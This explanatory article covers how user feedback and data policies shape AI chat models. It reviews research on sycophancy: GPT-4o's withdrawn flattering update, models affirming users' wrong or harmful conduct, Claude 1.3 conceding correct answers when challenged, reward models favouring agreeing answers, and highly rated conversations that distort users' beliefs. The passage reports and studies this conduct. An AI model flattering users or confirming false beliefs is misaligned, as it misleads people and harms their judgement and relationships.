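# How users' feedback shapes AI model behaviour: what keeping, deleting, editing and rating outputs does, and the evidence for drift

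## What feedback users give and where it goes

AI chat models such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Meta AI write text in answer to requests. Users constantly keep, discard or edit these answers, and occasionally give one a thumbs-up. These choices are user feedback, and they can change how a model answers later. Whether they produce a model that increasingly repeats users' own views back to them depends a good deal on where the feedback goes.

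Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a paragraph introducing her to a new team. She deletes the first two versions, asking again each time. The third is good enough, so she keeps it, cuts a sentence, changes "passionate about" to "interested in" and sends it to her colleagues. The next day she comes back and asks for a longer one.

The conversation now contains her request and the third paragraph. The company's servers probably hold a record that she asked for two replacements. Her edit was recorded only if she made it inside the product or pasted her version back into the chat, rather than leaving it in her email program. Her return shows up in the usage figures, but she never pressed a rating button.

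### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart, a star rating or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Everything the user in the example did is implicit feedback, which means that somebody else has to infer her judgement from her behaviour. Implicit feedback includes accepting, keeping, editing, deleting or regenerating an output (asking for another version of the same answer). It also includes the tone of the next message, continuing the conversation and returning the next day.

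*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Meta AI chatbot, lists several of these signals as candidates for training a model. It calls heart reactions "implicit", but they count as explicit feedback here because users give them deliberately, by holding a finger on a message and selecting the heart.

Explicit feedback is clear but rare. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, and Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations, and chats in which the user bonds with the AI. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Implicit feedback is plentiful, since every user either stays or leaves, but it is hard to attribute to a particular output. The user in the example may have come back because she liked the paragraph, or because she had another one to write.

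Users' ratings and retention are somewhat correlated. Among new Meta AI users, a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for factors such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day, but it doesn't establish whether better answers made people stay. The team behind the analysis warns that slow signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts are.

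### Context, memory and weights

Feedback can affect later answers by three routes, which differ in whom they reach and how long they last.

| Route | What changes | Whose answers change | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model reads before its next reply, including its own earlier replies | One user's, in one conversation | Until the conversation ends |
| Memory profile | Notes about the user that the product stores and adds to the context of later conversations | One user's, across many conversations | Until the user or the product removes the notes |
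| Weights | The numbers inside the model, which training sets | Those of everyone who uses the retrained model | Until another version replaces it |

Chatting does not change a model's weights, and the same weights serve many people at once. The computer produces each reply by running the whole context through them. If a user types "less gushing, please" and the next paragraph is plainer, that is because the context now contains her complaint. A new conversation won't include the complaint unless the product saved a note about it.

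When a user regenerates an answer, the product usually sends the model the conversation as it stood just before that answer, without the rejected version. Some products let the user flip back to rejected versions but still leave them out of the model's input. A third attempt therefore starts from exactly the same text as the first, and it differs because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. The input changes if the user explains in words what was wrong, or presses a button such as "make it shorter" that adds an instruction. An answer the user keeps becomes part of the input for every later reply in that conversation.

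Memory profiles keep information after a conversation ends. Gemini, for example, can draw on a user's past chats to personalise new ones, and the user can view, edit and delete the summary it keeps. People easily confuse memory with training. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users separate settings for the two, so a user who switches off memory may still be supplying training data, and ChatGPT may still use remembered details, such as the user's job, after they opt out of training.

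One user's choices affect the outputs other users get only through changes to the model's weights. For this to happen, a company has to collect the feedback, train the model on it and release the updated version. Companies do this within hours for some coding tools, but the cycle is usually much slower for general chat models.

### How a chat model learns from judgements

A chat model begins as a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but not yet good at answering people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training that follow.

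The model starts by imitating example answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats with other prompts.

People cannot score that many responses by hand, so companies train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well an output would go down. A common recipe starts from pairs. A person sees answers A and B and picks one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), such that the probability of the person choosing A is

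1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Han and colleagues used this type of reward model for helpfulness, with paid expert annotators making the choices.

For hearts, they needed a different reward model, because users react to single messages rather than comparing pairs. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the model's response and a label of 1 if the user had given a heart or 0 if not. A response therefore got a 0 whether the user hated it or liked it and moved on without giving a heart. They over-represented hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples, and the reward model learned to estimate the probability of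 a heart.

The team then trained a chat model on predicted hearts together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the procedure generated four responses, selected one and used it to update the model, a method called best-of-N selection. A penalty discouraged the new model from departing too far from its reference model, the version from which that round of training started. Without such a penalty, a model can develop odd behaviour that the reward model happens to score highly.

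All this dilutes any one user's feedback. Her heart reaction is one label among a million, and the reward from those labels is weighed against other rewards. OpenAI's considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, as well as whether users like them. The balance between them matters a great deal. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, endorsing and flattering users when sound judgement called for a different response.

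Feedback can also shape what people get without being used in training, by helping OpenAI choose between models it has already trained. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which it gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns with those of other users. A candidate that people like is more likely to be released to everyone. Even users who never rate anything can influence the choice by using the product more or less.

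### What companies may train on, and what deletion does

Whether the example user's conversation can be used to train the model depends on the product and her settings. The rules below were in force in late 2026 unless another date is given. They state what a company may do with a chat, so they don't show that any particular chat was used in training.

Under OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Free, Plus and Pro accounts share conversations for training by default, but users can switch this off. The opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced this choice in 2025, and withdrawing permission also excludes earlier chats from future training. Google ties training to a setting called Keep activity. It does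 not train its models on chats that a user has while the setting is off unless she sends feedback, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. In late 2024 it let only users in Brazil and Europe opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer a temporary or incognito chat that stays out of ordinary model training, and OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data by default. But OpenAI may use sessions in its Trusted Access programs for sensitive security work even when the user has opted out. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage rules.

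If a user rates a response, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's identity and may train on it. The business edition of that page applies the rule to companies' staff, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the rating buttons. If a user gives feedback while Keep activity is off, Google collects it along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them, and may keep what its reviewers have examined for up to three years. Meta's privacy policy of December 2025 covers prompts, responses and feedback, according to Naidu (2025) in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, which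 tracks changes to platforms' terms.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people who have opted out still contribute the conversations they cared enough to rate, but little else apart from the safety exceptions, so their ordinary chats are missing.

Deleting a whole chat differs from deleting one version of a paragraph, and its effect on training varies. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company will not train future models on a deleted chat, but the chat remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat (removed the user's identity) or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A de-identified copy can therefore remain after the original is deleted. For chats with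 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* limits the de-identification exception to users who allow training.

If human reviewers have already read a chat, Google likewise keeps it for up to three years, even after the user deletes it. These reviewers also write better responses for the models to learn from, so a chat can be used in training as a corrected example. Deleting a Gemini chat does stop the product from using it to personalise later answers, but is less effective at keeping it out of training.

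Meta's handling of deleted chats is the least certain. Axios reported in November 2024 that Meta would not use deleted AI chats for future training. On its current help page about deleting chats, Meta says it uses interactions with its AIs to improve them, but it does not say that deleted chats are excluded from future training.

Where deletion works, it removes the conversation from the training data but does not count against the answer, as a thumbs-down might. If users mostly delete chats that went badly, the company loses its record of those failures, and the chats left for training over-represent those that went well.

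### What would count as drift

Even if the paragraph the user gets the next day is plainer than the first three, that does not by itself show that the model has learned her taste. Preference-driven drift is a change in a model's behaviour over time, caused by users' choices and in the direction those choices favour. Evidence for drift has to establish every part of that definition.

A claim of drift requires evidence that the model's behaviour changed. The same request produced three different paragraphs within a few minutes, so one plainer paragraph a day later doesn't show a change. A researcher needs to run the same prompts before and after the suspected change and collect enough responses to each to average out chance variation.

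A change counts as an effect of feedback only if users' choices caused it. The company may instead have released a new model or rewritten the hidden instructions it places at the start of every conversation, or the user may have worded her request differently. Researchers can rule out these causes by varying only the feedback. They can run the same conversation with and without a paragraph the user kept, switch the memory profile on and off, or train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with users' ratings and one without.

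To count as drift towards users, the change must also go in the direction their choices favoured. Checking this means finding out what users preferred separately from what the model later did. If people consistently keep the shorter of two answers and a model trained on their choices starts writing longer ones, their feedback has changed the model, but not towards their preference.

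## What users reward when they rate, keep or delete an output

The user who kept the third paragraph about herself may have found it accurate or flattering. She may also have found it good enough that cutting a sentence was quicker than asking again, or run out of time while it was on the screen. The company's record is the same in every case. Deletions are as ambiguous, since people discard correct answers that are too long or unwelcome, and some regenerate a good answer to see another option. A heart can be ambiguous too, because Meta AI users often use one to say goodbye.

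A training procedure has no access to these reasons. It reinforces whatever approved answers tend to have in common, so the effect of feedback depends on which qualities make approval more likely and how much correctness contributes.

### Paid raters and agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for these qualities in the choices of paid raters. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own beliefs. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if neither did. The team modelled the probability that a rater prefers A as

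1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)),

where each φ is a feature's score and each α is how much that feature counts. This is the same curve that reward models use, except that named features make up the difference between the two answers' scores.

The fitted formula, which uses 23 features, predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in pairs that were not used to fit it. A large reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

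Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, so between two otherwise equal answers, the one that agreed with the user would be preferred at most about 56% of the time. Even an effect this small can matter a great deal when training pushes a model towards answers that score higher.

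The same team then tested whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive answer that agrees with a false claim. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each prompt, they paired an answer explaining why the user was wrong with one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

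Real users could judge answers better or worse than the crowdworkers did. They might do better because few will ever see a false answer picked from 4,096 candidates for its persuasiveness. They might do worse because the crowdworkers were judging somebody else's misconception, and a person who holds the misconception has more reason to like an answer that confirms it.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on choices like these, scored the agreeing answer above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a tendency to score fuller answers higher. When the correction included reasons, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

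The evidence is less clear on how much these preferences contributed to Claude 2's own sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of N answers, the chosen answers adopted users' false beliefs and repeated their mistakes less often as N grew. They did so even less often when the team added a request for truthful answers to the text the reward model scored, which made it favour truth more strongly. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its comments on a piece of writing to whether the user liked it. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

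### Advice that takes the user's side

Paid raters compare answers to other people's questions, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how people rate advice about their own conflicts (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*).

They first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, using 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer versions have since overtaken. For each source, they took the answers that stated an explicit position and calculated the share that affirmed what the asker had done or planned to do.

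According to the abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Press accounts have read this figure in two ways, but it is a gap in percentage points. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people affirmed the asker in 39% of these answers and the models did so in 77% to 94%. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

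These percentages leave out answers that took no explicit side, which made up about two-thirds of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. When those answers are included, people explicitly affirmed the asker about 12% of the time and GPT-5 about 39%. Most of the models still affirmed the asker more often than people did, but two of the smaller ones did not.

The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also affirmed an average of 47% of statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts.

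Cheng and colleagues tested whether users reward this in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the poster to be wrong, and read a reply that either sided with the participant or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They did not know that the team had instructed the model to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

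In the live chats, participants rated the affirming version's answers 9% higher for quality, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They placed 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its integrity, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Those who had talked to the affirming version were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects on conviction and amends were larger in the imagined dilemmas.

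The verdict itself, rather than a friendly tone, explains the higher ratings. One experiment used two versions of each reply, one in a warm, human style and one in a neutral, machine-like style, and style had no significant effect on ratings of quality.

Because the team assigned the versions at random, the experiments show that affirmation caused the better ratings. But the team instructed the other chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiments don't show how affirmation compares with balanced advice, and some of the gap may come from people disliking condemnation. The team also didn't establish who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. Finally, the team measured whether people said they would come back, which is weaker evidence than whether they did.

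### Ratings after users act on advice

If a user rates advice as soon as she reads it, the rating can't reflect how the advice turned out. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study, looked for evidence on this in real conversations with Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to find conversations that could leave a user worse able to run her own life. They distinguished three ways this might happen:

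- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are persecuting her.
- **Value-judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, for example by sending a breakup message word for word as the AI wrote it.

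Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. The team also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This held in every subject area the team checked.

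A much smaller group of conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In these, the share of thumbs-up was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgements. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But the share was still above average where users had come to hold false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of their beliefs, and most still held them. Ratings seem to fall when users notice that something has gone wrong, and a person who has accepted a false belief usually hasn't noticed.

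This doesn't show that individual users changed their minds about an answer, because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same people before and after they acted. The classifiers also relied partly on expressions of regret to identify advice that had gone badly, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising. A stronger test would have users rate the same advice on the day they receive it and again a month later.

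The people who rate outputs may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. The team could not say why. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the mix of users giving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may complain about bad code, so emotional conversations would make up more of the rated ones. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore receive different feedback from one year to the next even if no user's taste had changed.

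Anthropic tested whether its reward model favours disempowering answers, as users' thumbs ratings do. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N selection with the reward model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly had little effect on how common disempowering answers were, so the reward model neither clearly favoured them nor corrected for users' preference. However, the AI grader that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could hide a modest effect.

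### Corrections in chat logs

Users who type a complaint often explain what was wrong with an output, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't show. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, searched public chat logs for feedback in users' messages. They counted cues in the text, such as "that's wrong" or a rephrased question, but not subtler signs such as moving on to the next question. About 30% of the conversations they read by hand contained such feedback. Of the 101 comments they found, 37 repeated or rephrased a request, 31 pointed out an error, 24 asked for clarification and only nine were positive. Users may get a better answer by correcting a model, but they have little practical reason to thank it.

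The team then had a language model search a million conversations, which produced about 174,000 examples. In a test against the team's own reading, only 43% of the passages the model flagged were real feedback, although many of the errors were debatable. Even so, training on about 8,000 answers that users had praised improved three models that had not yet been trained to chat. A human judge preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

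Most of that improvement probably came from training on conversations of any kind. When the team trained the largest of the three models on randomly chosen conversations, AI judges preferred it to the untrained model in 64% to 75% of comparisons. When the team trained it on praised answers, they preferred it in 70% to 78%. Users' praise therefore added only about three to six percentage points, and training on complaints as well added another one to four.

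Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, relied mainly on complaints. (The name is an acronym, unrelated to preference-driven drift.) GPT-4 had labelled 12% of their roughly 89,000 ChatGPT conversations as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. For each reply that a user disliked, the model being trained read the complaint and wrote a new reply. Training then made the new reply more likely and the disliked one less likely. After two rounds, the smaller of their two models rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark built from difficult real requests.

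SPIN, a rival method that used the replies that had satisfied users as examples to imitate, lowered the same score to 37.9. Users' satisfaction may still be informative, because the drop could be due to how SPIN used those replies. It taught the model to prefer ChatGPT's old replies to its own, even though its own may often have been better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of approved replies became outdated as training continued. A reply that once pleased a user can be a poor example for a newer model, but specific faults are still worth avoiding.

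In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less encouraged by similar logs. They concluded that feedback reveals a good deal about users, such as when and why they become dissatisfied, but is noisy training material. Using what users said in their complaints, and not just the fact that they complained, helped models on a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

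Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the problem was largely in the scoring. They planted 2,000 errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in code, and had two models revise the answers with and without feedback on the error. They repeated this with 1,000 real complaints. A stronger AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also judged, without seeing the feedback, which of the two revisions was better overall. The last column below covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

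| Problem | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, and the smaller model gained most. But when assessing Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real answers, the judge chose the unfixed version or called a tie about two-thirds of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models are poor judges of errors they cannot correct without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it picked the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix itself and 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix.

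This weakens the case against feedback, because WildBench also relies on AI judges. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the models in this experiment had the complaint in their context while they revised a single answer, whereas Liu and colleagues asked whether training on complaints improves answers to new questions.

### When feedback improves a model

Feedback is most useful when the user has information the model lacks, such as whether the code ran, whether the summary left out a point she needed, or what she meant by an unclear request. Her complaint is especially informative if it names the fault. Her approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is good when she can't check it or would like it to be true.

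Even a well-founded complaint may be useful only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan, a vegan recipe is a better answer for him, but training the model to give everyone vegan recipes would make it worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should affect answers to other users. A human checker agreed with 86% of its classifications. The other complaints would be better kept in a memory profile or left in the conversation.

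Users can also be wrong when they complain. In their 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues answered models' replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A program that mines chat logs could easily record such a challenge as a complaint about a bad answer, and the apology that followed as an improvement. The test on real complaints in the table has the same weakness, because the AI checker assessed whether a revision did what the user asked, not whether the user was right. When a human annotator repeated some of those checks, the annotator and the AI checker agreed only slightly more often than chance. They agreed strongly on the planted errors, where the right answer was known.

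## How kept, deleted and edited outputs steer the rest of a conversation

Within a conversation, a user's choices affect later replies by determining which text stays in the context. When the user in the example later asked for a longer paragraph about herself, the model took the facts from the one she had kept. That paragraph was also an example of the style to use, so if it was effusive, the longer version would probably be effusive too.

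Models follow such samples because they were trained to predict the next piece of text, which favours picking up whatever pattern the earlier text follows. A letter that starts formally usually stays formal, and a page of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and people use it on purpose when they paste in two product descriptions to get a third in the same style. The model's own replies are also in the context, so they can act as examples even if nobody intended them to.

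Unless the user comments on a reply she keeps, it enters the context in the same form whether she loved it or barely tolerated it. If she edits it in her email program, the model still bases its next reply on the original wording.

### Choosing by regenerating

Deleting or regenerating a reply takes it out of the context, but doesn't make the model less likely to write something similar. Suppose a user describes an argument with her sister, and one answer in five endorses her side of it. She regenerates until she gets an endorsement, up to a limit of five answers. The chance that all five disappoint her is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that she gets one to keep is

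1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

She will read 3.4 answers on average. Although the fifth answer is no more likely to endorse her than the first, two-thirds of such conversations continue from an endorsing answer, compared with a fifth if she had always accepted the first answer. She is doing best-of-N selection by hand, and a theorem about that method becomes relevant once companies train on the results.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested deletion on six very small models working as agents, sending commands to other software. In one version of the set-up, a failed command was deleted before the model tried again. This multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6 without changing how many tasks succeeded, because deletion restored the context in which the model had chosen the failed command. Regenerating a chat answer likewise leaves the odds of each possible answer unchanged, although the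 wording usually differs.

Leaving a failure in view can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan also gave the models mistaken commands that they were unlikely to write themselves, and measured each command's probability among four candidates. The average probability was 0.06 before the command appeared in the record and 0.54 afterwards, even though an error message followed it. The command's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the command didn't help, but replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

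The closest thing a chat user can do is reword her request and regenerate the answer, which changes the context and removes the bad answer from it. Gumaan's largest model had only 1.7 billion weights, so the effects may be much smaller in current chat models.

### Errors left in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's past mistakes affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

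Accuracy might fall simply because the conversation gets long. To separate that effect from the effect of past mistakes, the team wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, so an error carried over from an earlier answer didn't count against later ones.

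When the conversation history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in these large models, an effect the team named self-conditioning. Larger models handled long conversations better but were still affected by their own errors, possibly because they are also better at continuing a pattern.

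Reasoning made a bigger difference. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that work through a problem before answering stayed stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. The set-up also removed earlier reasoning from the context, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to old answers, which they suggest may also explain the result.

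But reasoning doesn't protect models on every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing their own. On competition mathematics, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for open-weight models (those anyone can download). On ten hard problems from 2024, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, although GPT-5 lost about six points on two other sets.

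Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. The team also compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle, and found that attempts made with the wrong draft in the prompt resembled it more closely than attempts made from scratch.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the running-total task, a reasoning model could ignore its old answers and do the next sum. In the second experiment, the draft was an attempt at the same problem, and the model had to examine it. Keeping a flawed draft and asking the model to improve it is much like the second experiment.

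### How one answer changes the next

Kept answers can influence later replies even when they contain no errors. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested this by changing a single word. The conversation opens with a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong fills in the model's answer as Yes or No. A different question about the same subject follows, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Everything else is identical, so any difference in the second answer comes from the inserted word.

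Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the inserted word changed the probability of a second Yes by an average of 0.06 to 0.71, depending on the model. The 0.71 was for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and the next highest average was 0.22.

In all three base models, which have learned only to predict text, a first Yes usually made a second Yes more likely, but in 15 of the 19 models further trained to follow instructions, it usually made a second Yes less likely. Some of this decrease makes sense, since calling a tomato a fruit gives a reason to deny that it is a vegetable.

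Logic can't explain all of it, however. On the same questions, one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, moved in the same direction as the inserted answer on 12% of pairs when instructed to respond like a member of the public taking a survey, and on 81% when instructed to be a helpful assistant.

Armstrong also found that the inserted answer shifted each model's internal activity in a direction that was similar across topics, and that cancelling this shift removed at least 83% of the effect in every model. An earlier answer therefore does influence later ones, but it doesn't necessarily make them more like itself. The experiment used only yes/no questions, with inserted answers that the models had not chosen themselves, so it can't show how strongly a longer reply would steer a conversation.

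### Refusal, sycophancy and hallucination

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured repetition directly. They asked a model a series of questions on similar topics and recorded whether each reply was a refusal, was sycophantic or contained a hallucination (a wrong answer to a factual question). What they call a carryover effect is the difference between how often a behaviour followed a reply that showed it and how often it followed one that did not.

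The measure adds the chance that the behaviour continues once present to the chance that it stays absent once absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. When users suggested a wrong answer, the two chances were 0.25 and 0.89, which add up to 1.14. This means a reply had a 25% chance of being sycophantic if the previous reply was, and an 11% chance if it wasn't. The difference, 0.14, is the carryover, which the table gives in percentage points.

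| Behaviour and test | Three open-weight models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | Not tested | Not tested | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | Not tested | Not tested | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 33 | 23 | 40 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 | 5 | −1 | 13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
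| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Refusal has by far the highest figures in the first column, but these probably overstate the influence of the conversation history. Neighbouring questions were deliberately similar, so a model may have refused two in a row because both asked for something harmful. Carryover largely disappeared when the team shuffled the topics, which could happen whether the history or the similarity of the questions caused it.

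The last column is a better test because it compares replies to the same question after different previous replies. In that column, the figures for refusal fall to 17 and 5 points, and sycophancy carries over at least as strongly as refusal. The ranking is uncertain because this test used one fairly small model and only questions that had followed both kinds of reply.

The two sycophancy tests also measure different things. The team identified sycophancy by stock phrases, and a model that agrees with a user who is right has not made an error. The wrong-answer test is more relevant to the worry that a model will increasingly repeat a user's mistakes. On that test, carryover was modest in the open-weight models and close to zero in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

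These figures allow a rough estimate of how far a determined user could push a conversation towards endorsing her wrong claim. The estimate assumes that a reply endorses the claim 25% of the time after an endorsing reply and 11% of the time otherwise, and that only the latest reply matters. If she never regenerates, about 13% of the replies in a long conversation will endorse the claim. If she draws up to five answers at every turn and keeps the first endorsement, the share among the answers she keeps rises to about 65%. It would still reach about 50% if earlier replies had no effect and every answer had a 13% chance of endorsing the claim, so most of the increase comes from her selection rather than from a change in the model's answers.

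The influence would also fade quickly once she stopped choosing. Under the same assumptions, one endorsing reply raises the chance of an endorsement by 14 percentage points in the next reply and by only two in the one after. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had some influence of their own, though much less than the latest one. The actual decline may therefore be slower.

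### Correcting the record

Deleting or rewriting mistakes in the context may prevent further mistakes, but it can backfire when an agent has already acted on them. For example, if a user deletes the message in which an agent reports sending an email, the email has still been sent, but the agent can no longer see that report.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents just after they saved a wrong entry in a plan they were filling in, such as a week of meals and venues. They edited the agent's history in different ways, left the wrong entry in the plan and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished entries (usually three) that were right at the end.

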